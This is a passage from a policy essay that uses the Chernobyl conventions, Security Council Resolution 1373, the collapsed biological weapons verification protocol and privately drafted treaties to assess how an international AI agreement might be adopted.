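The undefined phrase "radiological safety significance" is more likely to be a result of fast drafting. The 1985 guidelines used the same words but added a practical test. If a plant's emergency plan called for alerting authorities outside the site, and the planning zone around the plant crossed a border, the neighbouring state should be told "forthwith". The treaty kept "forthwith" but dropped the test. The drafters had good reason to drop it, because the radioactivity from Chernobyl spread over much of Europe, far beyond any planning zone. But they put nothing in its place, so the government responsible for an accident decides whether it is serious enough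 to report.

That is a weakness in a treaty written after Chernobyl. The Soviet government at first denied that the accident was serious, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl's Legacy*. A government that did the same today could argue that it had broken no rule, at least until measurements abroad proved otherwise.

Enforcement is also weak, because neither treaty provides for inspections or penalties. A state that thinks another has broken the rules must consult it, and after a year can take the dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice. However, any state can reject both procedures when it joins. The Byelorussian republic did so while promising to apply the duties early, as did Bahrain in 2011.

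The Assistance Convention goes further and lets states opt out of the rules on immunity, tax and lawsuits. The State Department thought problems in these areas might stop countries from helping at all. Governments had been raising the liability problem since the early 1980s and had identified their disagreements in earlier talks without resolving them, so the drafters probably knew before they met where they would need an opt-out.

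### A text without numbers

Neither treaty sets a radiation level, a distance or a deadline in hours, which has helped the wording to last. The 1984 guidelines had a technical annex listing useful equipment, such as remote sensing devices, mechanical robots and "computing aids", which the drafters left out of the treaties. The guidelines also relied on IAEA safety publications from 1981 and 1982 for their emergency categories and planning zones. The agency later replaced that whole series of more than 200 publications with about 70 new standards, so a treaty that had copied those references would have cited documents no longer in use.

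Since 1989 the IAEA has kept a manual that details how to carry out the operational articles of both treaties. The IAEA could issue the 2004 edition without asking parliaments to ratify it. The Notification Convention had 80 parties in May 1998, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* now lists 136, including four international organisations.

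The negotiators of a later treaty, the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, deliberately made the same choice. According to IAEA Bulletin, they avoided referring to detailed safety standards so as not to cause a "stagnation of nuclear safety". The drawback is vagueness, because governments can argue indefinitely over "significance", whereas everyone can see whether a country has crossed a numerical limit.

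### The treaties in use, from Goiânia to Fukushima

States first invoked the Assistance Convention in 1987, a year after its adoption, in response to a radiological accident in the Brazilian city of Goiânia. The IAEA and several countries sent help. Over the next decade the agency coordinated assistance in places such as El Salvador, Estonia and Viet Nam, whether or not the state concerned had signed the treaty.

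As of 1998, no state had formally invoked the Notification Convention. In 1988, when the Soviet satellite Cosmos 1900 was about to fall to Earth, the Soviet government told the IAEA that it would invoke the convention if necessary. After an incident at a Russian reactor near St Petersburg in 1991, the IAEA used its new emergency centre to collect and pass on the facts. Perhaps no accident in those years was serious enough for the duty to notify to apply, or perhaps governments found it easier to share information informally than to declare that their accident threatened neighbouring countries.

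The accident at Fukushima in Japan was a much harder test of the treaty. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami knocked out the plant's power supply, and the cores of three reactors melted. Unlike the Soviet government after Chernobyl, Japanese regulators were in contact with the IAEA the same day. In early April, however, the plant's operator released water with low levels of radioactivity into the Pacific, and South Korea complained that it had received no warning. Whether Japan owed it one depended on the phrase that the drafters had left undefined in 1986, and under the treaty Japan was the first to interpret that phrase.

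Critics also complained that the IAEA mostly relayed Japanese data when the public wanted an independent assessment. Article 4 of the Notification Convention requires the agency to do little more than pass on the information it receives. In September 2011 the IAEA's members approved an action plan that extended its emergency role to analysis and forecasts, without changing the treaty. An AI equivalent, including the incident channel that the US government announced with China in September 2026, will need to establish who decides whether an event is worth reporting.

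### Why it took only five months

The existing guidelines are one explanation for the speed. Experts had 26 days to define a reportable accident, list the contents of a report and divide the costs of foreign help, and the guidelines clearly saved time by giving them agreed answers. But the guidelines had been available since January 1985, and governments showed no sign of turning them into a treaty until Chernobyl. The IAEA is another explanation, but in 1985 its Board could already call a drafting meeting, its members could already adopt the result, and it already kept a list of national contacts.

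After the accident, the IAEA's lawyers write, the nuclear community set out to rebuild public confidence in nuclear energy, which gave every country with reactors a reason to sign. The Soviet position may have mattered most. An IAEA document dated 20 May 1986 carried a statement by Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, calling for an international regime for the safe development of nuclear energy, and the Board ordered the drafting the next day. The IAEA record shows that Hungary thanked the Soviet government at the special session for its specialists' open account of the accident. Hungary was a Soviet ally, so its praise is weak evidence of how open the specialists had been.

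Moscow had shown signs of change before Chernobyl. In 1983 the Soviet Union agreed to join the IAEA's incident reporting system and told other countries about a serious fire the previous year at its nuclear plant in Armenia. The United States held back from the system because it feared it would give more information than it received. In 1986 both governments wanted an agreement. Washington had sought an assistance treaty since 1981, and Moscow needed to show that it would behave better next time.

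The modest duties were probably just as important. The two treaties apply only after something has gone wrong, and they do not require any government to change how it builds or runs a reactor. Other nuclear treaties, negotiated at the same agency, took much longer:

| Treaty | Advisory rules already in place | Talks to adoption | Adoption to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Notification Convention | Guidelines of 1985 | Two months | One month |
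| Assistance Convention | Guidelines of 1984 | Two months | Five months |
| Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material | Recommendations of 1972 | Up to four years (about 1975 to 1979) | More than seven years |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | IAEA safety standards | Two years (1992 to 1994) | More than two years |

The treaty on physical protection, which covers guarding nuclear material against theft, had advisory rules to build on but did not follow a disaster. The Convention on Nuclear Safety had advisory rules and followed Chernobyl, but it deals with how a country regulates its own reactors, and experts met seven times before a conference could adopt it. The comparison is imperfect because the shock of Chernobyl had faded by 1992. Still, it suggests that guidelines and a crisis produce a treaty in months mainly when the treaty requires little of governments. An AI agreement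 on reporting accidents could plausibly be adopted as quickly as the 1986 conventions. An agreement limiting the training of models would require more of governments than the Convention on Nuclear Safety did, and would probably take longer even with a finished draft.

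## How the Security Council imposed an unratified treaty on terrorist financing

The UN Security Council bound every state to rules on terrorist financing within seventeen days of the attacks of 11 September 2001, using wording from a treaty that only four states had ratified. After Chernobyl, governments had taken five months to turn existing guidelines into treaties, which each state could choose whether to join. The Council is responsible for international peace and security and has fifteen members, five of them permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

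### The 1999 convention

The treaty was the United Nations' *International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism* (1999). France led the initiative within the G8, a group of major powers. According to a treaty document of the US Congress, France, the United States and other G8 members wrote the draft. The UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, ordered negotiations in December 1998.

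A committee began work on the French draft in March 1999, according to *International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism*, a short history of the talks from the UN Audiovisual Library of International Law. Several articles closely followed a 1997 treaty on terrorist bombings, so the negotiators could concentrate on what was new. A working group held 11 meetings in less than two weeks that autumn (United Nations, 1999). The General Assembly's legal committee approved the text without a vote, and the Assembly adopted it on 9 December, nine months after the talks began.

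Article 2 of the convention makes it an offence to provide or collect funds, unlawfully and wilfully, with the intention or knowledge that someone will use them for certain acts. These include the crimes in nine older treaties listed in an annex, such as hijacking and hostage-taking, and any other act intended to kill or seriously injure a civilian in order to intimidate a population or pressure a government or international organisation. The donor is guilty even if nobody spends the money on an attack. *The International Convention on the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism*, a Canadian parliamentary paper, points out that the convention never defines "terrorism" but makes its meaning clear by describing these acts.

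States that join the convention must make terrorist financing a crime, hold companies liable as well as individuals, freeze the money, and either prosecute suspects or extradite them. They cannot refuse to help a foreign investigation on grounds of bank secrecy. The convention also gives suspects a right to fair treatment under human rights law, and it lets a state refuse extradition if it has substantial grounds to believe that the real motive for the request is the suspect's religion, ethnic origin or political opinion.

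The convention needed 22 ratifications to enter into force, whereas the nuclear accident treaties had needed three. More than 40 states had signed it by 11 September 2001, but only Botswana, Sri Lanka, the United Kingdom and Uzbekistan had ratified it, according to Verdragenbank's *International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism*, a Dutch government record of signatures and ratifications. Requiring only three ratifications would not have helped much, because the convention would have been in force for five months before the attacks but only for those four states. The convention also had no clause on provisional application.

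### What the Council copied and what it left out

The resolution came from the United States, as Szasz noted in *The Security Council Starts Legislating* (2002), although the US Senate had not yet approved the convention. The Council adopted the resolution unanimously on the night of 28 September, in a public meeting that lasted from 10:50 to 10:53, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001).

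The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1373 (2001)* needed no ratification because the Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows the Council to take binding decisions when it finds a threat to peace. Under Article 25 of the Charter, all UN members have agreed to carry out the Council's decisions. The resolution's paragraphs that begin with "Decides" bind all states, while those that begin with "Calls upon" only urge them to act. Several of its provisions are nearly identical to the convention's, as the international lawyer Stefan Talmon observed in *The Security Council as World Legislature* (2005).

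| Subject | Convention of 1999 | Resolution 1373 |
|---|---|---|
| States bound | Those that ratify, once 22 have done so | All states, immediately |
| Financing offence | Funds for the acts described in Article 2 | Similar wording, but for "terrorist acts", with no definition (para. 1) |
| Freezing assets | Money used or set aside for the offence, and its proceeds (Art. 8) | All assets of people who commit or assist terrorist acts, "without delay" (para. 1) |
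| Help with investigations | "The greatest measure of assistance", whatever the bank secrecy rules (Art. 12) | The same phrase, with nothing on bank secrecy (para. 2) |
| Suspects | Prosecute or extradite (Art. 10) | Bring to justice (para. 2) |
| Companies and banks | Company liability, customer checks, reports of suspicious transactions (Arts 5, 18) | No equivalent rules |
| Protection of suspects | Fair treatment, visits from their own government, limits on extradition (Arts 9, 15, 17) | None |
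| Border controls, recruitment, supply of weapons | Not covered | Binding duties (para. 2) |
| Leaving | One year's notice (Art. 27) | No exit and no end date |

The resolution's most important omission is the convention's definition of the offence. The convention requires a prosecutor to connect the money to an act described in Article 2, whereas the resolution lets each government decide which acts are terrorist. A government can therefore treat funds for a banned opposition group as terrorist finance. Governments may have found it easier to agree on a word that each could interpret differently. Lack of time does not explain the omission, because the Council could have referred to Article 2 in one line.

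The resolution also broadened the power to freeze assets. The convention covers money intended for an attack, but the resolution covers everything owned by a person involved in terrorism. The resolution omits the convention's protection for the rights of third parties acting in good faith. Its only reference to human rights is in a non-binding paragraph about screening asylum seekers.

Although the Council was willing to impose the contents of a treaty, it was reluctant to make states join one. Paragraph 3 only calls on states to join the convention "as soon as possible". Szasz compares this with the Council's very harsh 1991 resolution on Iraq after the Gulf War, which merely "invited" Iraq to ratify the treaty banning biological weapons.

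### How the Council followed compliance

Resolution 1373 created the Counter-Terrorism Committee, made up of all fifteen Council members, and called on every state to report to it within 90 days. Szasz traces the design to the committees the Council uses to monitor sanctions, such as the one it set up in 1999 when Afghanistan refused to hand over Osama bin Laden.

The resolution does not give the committee power to inspect or punish anyone. It calls on governments to report but does not order them to, although the Council added that it was determined to take "all necessary steps" to ensure full implementation. Jeremy Greenstock, the British ambassador who chaired the committee, said governments came to its meetings with questions about substance. According to Talmon, he had half expected complaints about the Council. As chairman, Greenstock had reason to describe the committee's work favourably,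 but the other evidence from those months is consistent with his account.

The committee's main weakness was that it relied on what governments chose to tell it. *The Security Council as World Legislator* (2006), Chesterman's report on a 2004 panel discussion, describes a Council that has few staff of its own and depends almost entirely on member states for information. An AI resolution with the same arrangement would depend on governments for information about their own developers.

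### The rush to ratify

Four states had ratified the convention in the twenty months before the attacks, and eighteen more joined in the following six months. Antigua and Barbuda became the twenty-second on 11 March 2002, and the convention entered into force on 10 April. Nearly 50 states, including China, had signed it in one week in November 2001. It had 79 parties by April 2003, according to *Status of the Convention as of April 15, 2003*. Almost every state has now joined, including Iran in October 2025.

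It is hard to say how much of this the resolution caused, because the resolution came only seventeen days after the attacks and governments were reacting to both. Since it already required states to criminalise terrorist financing and freeze assets, it probably made ratification easier, but it may also have made ratification less urgent. Of the permanent members, France ratified in January 2002, the United States in June and Russia in November, but China did not ratify until April 2006.

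National parliaments still had to act. The US Senate approved the convention soon after the attacks, but Szasz records that Congress had to pass a law to carry it out before the country could ratify it, and President Bush signed that law only on 25 June 2002. The United States therefore ratified the convention nine months after proposing the resolution that drew on it. Resolution 1373 had a similar limit, because a duty to make something a crime has little practical effect until national law does so.

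### Was the Council making law?

Talmon considers Resolution 1373 legislation. By his definition, a resolution is legislation when its duties are general and abstract, apply to an indefinite number of cases, and usually have no time limit. He contrasts it with Resolution 1390 of 2002, which ordered a freeze on the assets of bin Laden, al-Qaeda, the Taliban and their associates. Resolution 1373 uses the same terms for anyone who commits a terrorist act, anywhere. Costa Rica's representative told the General Assembly that the Council had "enacted legislation for the rest of the international community" for the first time in history.

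This was a broad claim of power, because international law normally binds states only with their consent. Marschik argued in *The Security Council as World Legislator* (2005) that such lawmaking overrides the principles of a state's freedom to refuse a rule and the legal equality of the states that make it. In 1995, the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal observed that the UN has no legislature in the technical sense, but accepted that the Council can make binding decisions. Some critics conclude that the Council may deal only with a particular situation and for a limited time.

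Defenders answer that the Charter contains no such limit and that treaties are too slow for urgent threats. The law of the sea convention took twelve years to negotiate. They can also point to a January 2002 Council debate on carrying out Resolution 1373. Thirty-seven states and the Palestinian observer spoke, and Talmon reports that none of them objected to the Council's lawmaking. Even Mexico did not object, although it had earlier complained that the Council exceeded its powers when it created war crimes tribunals. The legal scholar Luis Miguel Hinojosa Martínez examined the Charter and the reactions of states and concluded that the Council has a legislative capacity.

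However, governments' silence a few months after a massacre is weak evidence that they agreed in principle. A better test came in April 2004, when the Council used the same method in Resolution 1540, which required all states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state groups. This time many governments objected. India complained that the Council was increasingly taking on powers to make law for everyone, and Egypt denied that the Council had any legislative authority. Pakistan protested at obligations that "their Governments and sovereign legislatures have not freely accepted". China supported the resolution as a way to fill a gap, but wanted a global treaty in the long term.

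The Council still adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously. Unlike in 2001, governments had debated the subject in an open meeting six days before the vote, which gave opponents time to prepare, and no recent disaster made objecting look indecent. The subject was also more sensitive, since Pakistan feared that the duties would affect its national security and right of self-defence. The 1999 convention, by contrast, had been public for almost two years when the Council borrowed from it. The Assembly's legal committee had approved its text without a vote, so there was little earlier opposition to its contents that could resurface in the crisis.

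Gadi Ezra has more recently separated the question of whether the Council has the authority to legislate from whether it should. On the second question, Chesterman argues that the qualities that make the Council a good police officer, such as its ability to act fast, make it a poor legislator. One of his panellists, the lawyer Thomas Franck, suggested that the Council should have to consult other states before it adopts general rules. Chesterman accepted "legislation by the few" only with the continuing consent of the many, partly because states can ignore a resolution they consider illegitimate.

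### The veto and AI

A resolution of this kind needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no vote against from a permanent member. A permanent member that dislikes a text but does not want to block it can abstain, a practice the International Court of Justice accepted in 1971. The permanent members' consent was easy to obtain in 2001 because the duties were aimed at terrorists, whom none of the five wanted to be seen protecting, and because other governments had to change their laws just as much as the five did.

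Permanent members can also use this power for their own benefit. In 2002 the Council asked the International Criminal Court to delay for twelve months any investigation of personnel on UN operations from countries that had not joined the court. The exemption suited the United States, which was one of those countries. Talmon counts this resolution and its 2003 renewal as Council legislation too. Many states criticised both because the Council had identified no threat to peace.

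Limits on AI development would fall mainly on companies in the United States and China. Either government could veto such a resolution, and the United States told the Council in September 2025 that it rejected centralised international control of AI. Preparing a text in advance would not remove the veto, so a single unconvinced permanent member could block the limits even if a disaster had persuaded most of the world.

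Rules on the misuse of AI by others have better prospects because they resemble those in Resolutions 1373 and 1540. The Council could require all states to criminalise the use of AI to design biological weapons, or to protect model weights from theft. It could use wording from any draft, including a private one, since its decisions do not depend on who wrote the text or how many states have ratified it.

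If the United States and China agreed to limit AI training, the Council could extend those limits to every other country within days. The other countries would have more reason for the complaint they made in 2004, because the two countries writing the rules would also be home to the leading developers. Both would sit on any monitoring committee modelled on the 2001 committee, and either could veto sanctions against itself.

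A resolution without an end date is also difficult to change, because any permanent member can veto a decision to amend or repeal it. If the resolution contained a compute threshold that became outdated, a permanent member whose companies benefited from the old figure could keep it in place.

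## Why the biological weapons protocol went unused after the anthrax letters

States had been officially negotiating a protocol to police the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention's ban on biological weapons since 1995, and by 2001 the text was nearly finished. The United States rejected it that year, about eight weeks before the first anthrax letters were posted. The letters killed five people in the United States that autumn. The emergency seemed to match the protocol closely, but the United States did not reconsider.

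### A ban without inspectors

The convention forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, and 143 states had joined it by July 2001. It has no inspectorate and does not require members to declare their laboratories. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, members can consult one another or complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action. Christopher Shays, who chaired a congressional hearing published as the House Committee on Government Reform's *The Biological Weapon Convention* (2001), said the convention lacked inspections and mandatory declarations because governments did not see germ weapons as a significant military threat during the Cold War.

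The collapse of the Soviet Union revealed that its government had run an enormous weapons programme in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. *Strengthening the BWC* (Tucker 1998) listed Iran, Iraq, North Korea and Libya among the other members whose activities worried governments. From 1987 states exchanged information about their biological work to build confidence, but no treaty obliged them to, and the exchange proved inadequate. In 1991 they began a two-year study of whether verification was feasible. A special conference in 1994 set up the Ad Hoc Group, a negotiating body open to all members, to write a binding protocol.

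### The chairman's text

The group worked from a "rolling text" that had grown to 343 pages by 2001, full of brackets around disputed wording. After months of private consultations, its chairman, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, issued his own version on 30 March 2001. It had 210 pages, with 30 articles, three annexes and nine appendices, according to the Arms Control Association, an American research group. Tóth took most of it from the rolling text and proposed a compromise on every open issue.

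| Element | What it involved | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | States report the facilities and activities most relevant to weapons, including biodefence | United States: most relevant sites would stay undeclared |
| Transparency visits | Inspectors visit declared facilities chosen at random | United States and drug companies: little chance of finding anything, and a risk to secrets |
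| Clarification visits | Inspectors settle questions about a declaration | Drug companies: the same risks. China: unhappy with the terms |
| Investigations | Inspectors examine a suspected violation, at a facility or an outbreak, after a vote by the members' executive council | China: unhappy with how the council would decide |
| New organisation | A permanent body runs the system | United States: overlap with existing bodies |

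Tóth had already softened the rules on visits considerably. The Arms Control Association's *Tóth Issues Draft BWC Protocol, Reactions in Geneva Mixed* explains that a state's chance of receiving a visit rose with the number of facilities it declared, but the draft capped visits to any one state or facility. Many large makers of drugs and antibiotics were exempt at least until the protocol's first review, due within five years of its entry into force.

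Inspectors would also have worked under "managed access", rules that the draft took almost unchanged from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The inspectors and the host negotiate what the inspectors may see. The host can shield confidential material, but must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' questions another way.

More than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states said in late July that Tóth's text should be the basis for a final decision, but this support may have been weaker than it looked. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, reports that in the spring China, Cuba and Pakistan still regarded the rolling text as the only basis for negotiation. China called parts of Tóth's text "one-sided". The institute also reports that some delegates suspected others of endorsing Tóth's text in July to "score cheap points" before an American rejection that nearly everyone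 expected.

### The American rejection

That rejection came on 25 July 2001, in a long statement by Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator. His reasons appear in USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), a text issued by the State Department's information service:

- Number of sites. Factories that make the ingredients of chemical weapons are few and easy to recognise, so inspectors can list and visit them all. Almost any sizeable biological laboratory could be turned to weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands of them, perhaps tens of thousands.
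- Poor targeting. States would declare an almost random selection of these sites, and inspectors would visit a random selection of those. Most visits would take place in the countries least likely to cheat.
- Biodefence. The United States had the largest declared programme for defending against germ weapons, and full declarations could expose sensitive work.
- Business secrets. Visitors might work out a company's capacity or production methods, and rivals could use the process to make false accusations.
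- Export controls. Some states wanted Western governments to give up their joint controls on exports of biological equipment in return for accepting inspections.
- Ratification. The text did not meet conditions that the US government thought necessary for Senate approval.

Mahley said that no modification would fix the draft. Rissanen (2001) called this a "double rejection" in *United States Rejects Protocol*, because it rejected both the text and any further effort to negotiate one like it. India's ambassador, Rakesh Sood, told the same session that he was confident of concluding a protocol (*Statement by Ambassador Rakesh Sood*, 2001).

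American officials had been more favourable to a protocol under the previous administration. At the September 2000 hearing, Susan Koch of the Defense Department testified that the department "fully supports" efforts to reach one, provided it protected biodefence and export controls. She was endorsing the terms that American negotiators were then seeking, not the compromise that Tóth produced six months later. She also testified that inspectors and monitors had carried out 270 activities at the department's sites under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and that she knew of no case in which they had exposed sensitive information. That weakens Mahley's objection about secrets, though a chemical weapons store is more like a military base than a commercial drug plant.

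### What the drug companies accepted

The American pharmaceutical industry accepted some kinds of inspection. In August 2000, members of its trade association, PhRMA, published a joint article with members of the Federation of American Scientists, which favoured strong verification. The article, *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* by Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, reports that both organisations supported annual declarations and investigations of suspected violations but disagreed over all other visits. The scientists considered these visits essential, whereas the companies thought the risk to trade secrets and reputations outweighed any benefit.

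Both organisations also wanted American law to let site managers, rather than government officials, decide what inspectors could see. Companies would help prepare and approve declarations about their own facilities, and would comment on proposed inspectors. PhRMA's members thought passing such a law before ratification would ease their fears and increase their support for the protocol.

Industry officials' main technical argument, which Seachrist reported in the trade publication BioWorld, was that routine visits would be scheduled well in advance, so a guilty laboratory could clean up by flushing its equipment with bleach. This objection is reasonable, but it applies best to visits meant to catch violators. Routine visits in Tóth's text had the more modest purpose of making declared facilities more transparent.

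The industry's influence on the American decision is hard to judge. Mahley raised the same concerns about proprietary information as the companies, and PhRMA had pressed its case with the government while declining Shays's invitation to testify in public. But Tóth's exemption would have spared many large companies routine visits for years, and several of Mahley's objections, such as those about biodefence and export controls, had little to do with drug companies.

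### Was the text worth adopting?

James Leonard, a former American ambassador for disarmament, told a congressional hearing two weeks before the rejection that the protocol had clear imperfections but would still make the United States safer (USINFO 2001). Other defenders thought Mahley had set the wrong test. In their view, inspectors did not need to find a weapon, because a government planning to build one would have to worry that a false declaration or a refusal to admit inspectors would draw attention. Investigators could also go to undeclared sites, which partly answered the complaint about poor targeting.

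The sceptics' strongest argument was that peaceful and military research can look the same. According to an analysis from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, the inspections could show neither compliance nor violation because the two kinds of research differ largely in intent. A violator would keep its weapons work out of the facilities it declared and classify the rest as confidential. Some arms control specialists added that the talks would have stalled even without the American statement, because other governments were holding out for terms that would have weakened the convention.

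Neither side could test its case, because nobody had ever run such a system for biology. The defenders had a stronger argument when they said that the alternative was no system at all. But Mahley was right that chemistry was a poor guide to biology, and his distinction between the two is useful for AI. Developers train the most advanced models in a small number of very large data centres, which inspectors could probably list much as they list chemical plants. A trained model can run in far more places, so policing its use would be more like policing biology.

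### The anthrax letters and the review conference

The first letters were postmarked 18 September 2001, a week after the attacks on New York and Washington. They and a second batch in October went to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and seventeen others fell ill.

On 1 November President Bush proposed his own measures to strengthen the convention, including national laws making germ weapons a crime, a UN procedure for investigating suspicious outbreaks, and better national control over dangerous pathogens. Supporters of the protocol welcomed the statement as a sign that Washington wanted to return to the talks. The proposals did not revive the protocol. Late that month, BioCentury's *Biowarfare protocol threatens U.S. industry* (2001) still reported American opposition, on the grounds that the draft could weaken biodefence and expose drug companies.

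The convention's members met in Geneva on 19 November for a review conference, held about every five years. On the opening day John Bolton, the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Syria, Iran and Sudan of pursuing germ weapons, breaking an unwritten rule against naming countries. According to Paris in the *Houston Journal of International Law*, Bolton said that some would have avoided naming countries before 11 September but that "the world has changed". He concluded that if the danger came from a few known governments, it made more sense to accuse and pressure them than to send inspectors to everyone, the opposite of what supporters of the protocol had hoped.

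On the last day, 7 December, the American delegation proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. Other delegations refused, and the members suspended the conference for a year rather than let it fail. When they met again in November 2002, they agreed only to annual meetings on subjects such as national laws and the security of pathogens.

### Why the emergency did not revive the text

The most obvious reason is that the American government had just rejected the protocol. Mahley's statement followed a review at the most senior levels, and he had ruled out both the draft and any amended version. Returning to the draft in October would have meant admitting a serious mistake within three months of making it. Mahley dated the objections to the first sessions in 1995, before the group had a full draft, so publishing Tóth's text may have mostly revealed opposition that already existed.

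The treaty on terrorist financing had raised no such difficulty that September, because the United States had already signed it and could copy from it without reversing its position. The reason an official draft has stalled matters, because a text that governments have been too busy to ratify is more ready for use in an emergency than one that a major power has rejected.

The source of the letters also mattered, because the protocol was for dealing with foreign governments that broke the convention, and the evidence did not show that one had. Investigators soon found that the spores belonged to the Ames strain, which American laboratories used in research, and in November 2001 the FBI published a profile of the sender as a lone man with some scientific background. In 2008, after the suicide of Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, the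 FBI named him as the sole culprit. A National Research Council panel found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the spores came from.

A foreign attack might have helped the protocol's supporters more, although Bolton's speech suggests the Bush administration would have preferred sanctions or force. A domestic attack made other governments less likely to demand action, since none had suffered it or could be blamed for it.

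The protocol's routine declarations and visits would also have done little to stop the sender. Fort Detrick would have been an obvious site to declare, but visitors could not have noticed that one employee with legitimate access intended to misuse a small quantity of spores. Vetting staff, securing pathogens and criminalising their misuse were more direct responses, and Bush's proposals went in that direction, as did Security Council Resolution 1540 in 2004. The protocol's provisions for investigating suspicious outbreaks did fit the event. Bush asked the UN for something similar, so his administration evidently saw some value in such investigations without the rest of the protocol.

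This part could not easily be adopted on its own, because Tóth's text was a package. States that disliked inspections had accepted them in return for promises on trade and technology, and removing one article would have reopened the negotiations. The modules that Wilkinson and colleagues propose for AI would avoid this problem only if governments have not accepted one module in return for another. An AI agreement designed to limit the training of advanced models would be just as poorly suited to a disaster in which one person misused a model that was already public.

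The other states could in theory have gone ahead without the United States, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did in 1997. They did not, probably because a verification system that left out the world's largest biodefence programme and much of its biotechnology industry seemed hardly worth its cost. China's and Iran's doubts about the text would also have mattered more once the Americans had left.

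### The text after 2001

No government has adopted Tóth's text, but states have never formally abandoned the negotiation that produced it. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) notes that the group's creation does not replace or change the Ad Hoc Group's 1994 mandate. Governments could therefore legally resume the talks, but after a quarter of a century they would have to revise the draft. Some of its declarations depended on work with listed disease agents. In August 2026 the working group's chairman, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, pointed to reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. A list compiled in 2001 could not have included such viruses.

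The convention's members set up the working group at their 2022 review conference, putting verification back on the agenda. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference, said that it had broken "a 21-year-old deadlock". The group covers seven subjects, including verification, but its main practical proposals are for two new bodies, one to review scientific developments and the other to promote cooperation between members. The draft only lists topics that future discussions of verification might cover.

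The group missed its first target in December 2025, when it closed a session without adopting its final report. By the end of the August 2026 session, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), delegates had agreed 93.5 per cent of the draft, formally or informally. The figure overstates their progress because, under the group's consensus rule, states accept each paragraph on the assumption that they will later accept the whole, and they can withdraw from every part if the whole fails. States still disagree about technology transfers, as they did in 2001. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that some states want easier access to biological materials while others insist on their right to refuse exports.

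CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the two countries that have raised objections in recent sessions. It also records that the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, nonetheless called a binding protocol with effective verification a priority in September 2026, according to Novosti's *Lavrov upozorio* (2026), a Serbian newspaper report. Russia can make that demand at little risk as long as the United States is likely to refuse it.

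The group has five negotiating days left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before it reports to a review conference in 2027. In August, Bencini was optimistic that the group would finish, but warned that without agreement the process "risks imploding" and that governments would not repeat the effort.

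## Treaties first drafted by private experts

Private drafters have no mandate from states, unlike the negotiators of the biological weapons protocol, so somebody has to bring their text into an official process before governments can adopt it. Two groups have gotten their texts into such a process since the 1990s. One text was a treaty to abolish nuclear weapons, and the other was a treaty on crimes against humanity, which are acts such as murder, enslavement and torture that form part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. No single disaster prompted either text, and governments have moved slowly on both subjects.

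### The Model Nuclear Weapons Convention

In July 1996 the International Court of Justice declared unanimously that states have a duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith and to conclude those negotiations. In December the UN General Assembly called for negotiations on a convention to ban and eliminate nuclear weapons, but the nuclear powers did not begin any. A group of lawyers, scientists, physicians, former diplomats and activists wrote a treaty themselves and published it in April 1997, as Reaching Critical Will's *Nuclear Weapons Convention* recounts.

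The drafters met repeatedly over several months, according to Weiss's account on the website of the Lawyers' Committee on Nuclear Policy, an American group. They wanted to show that a treaty was feasible despite the complexity of the subject, so some members played sceptics and argued with the advocates, sometimes heatedly. They did not expect their text to become a treaty as it stood.

The text first gained official standing in November 1997, when the UN Secretary-General circulated it to member states at Costa Rica's request. The drafters issued a revised version in April 2007, and Costa Rica submitted it the next month to a meeting on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) (United Nations, *Model Nuclear Weapons Convention*, 2007). The NPT is the 1968 treaty that recognises five nuclear powers, commits all its members to pursue disarmament and forbids the others from acquiring nuclear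 weapons.

In December 2007 Costa Rica and Malaysia sent the revised model to the General Assembly. In their covering letter (United Nations, *Letter dated 17 December 2007*, 2008), they called it "a work in progress" and said that a real convention would not replicate it exactly. They were sponsoring a discussion, and neither committed to defending particular clauses.

The 2007 version gives states fifteen years to disarm, in five phases:

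- Within one year, they disable all their weapons, take them off alert and remove the targeting data.
- Within two years, they withdraw the weapons from deployment sites and separate the warheads from missiles and aircraft.
- Within five years, the United States and Russia cut their stockpiles to at most 1,000 warheads each, and China, France and the United Kingdom to at most 100 each.
- Within ten years, these ceilings fall to 50 and 10.
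- Within fifteen years, no warheads remain.

A new agency would check compliance. Any member could demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere on another member's territory, and inspectors could arrive on 12 hours' notice. The agency's executive council could stop an inspection only by a three-quarters vote. Individuals would have a duty to report violations, and this duty would override national security laws and employment contracts.

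The model is about 70 pages long but incomplete. Most of the deadlines and warhead ceilings are in square brackets, which mark wording on which the drafters disagreed or saw alternatives. The articles on declarations, destruction and inspections all refer to a Verification Annex, which the drafters left for a real negotiation. A government that took up the model in an emergency would have had the timetable and the institutions, but not the detailed procedures for checking compliance.

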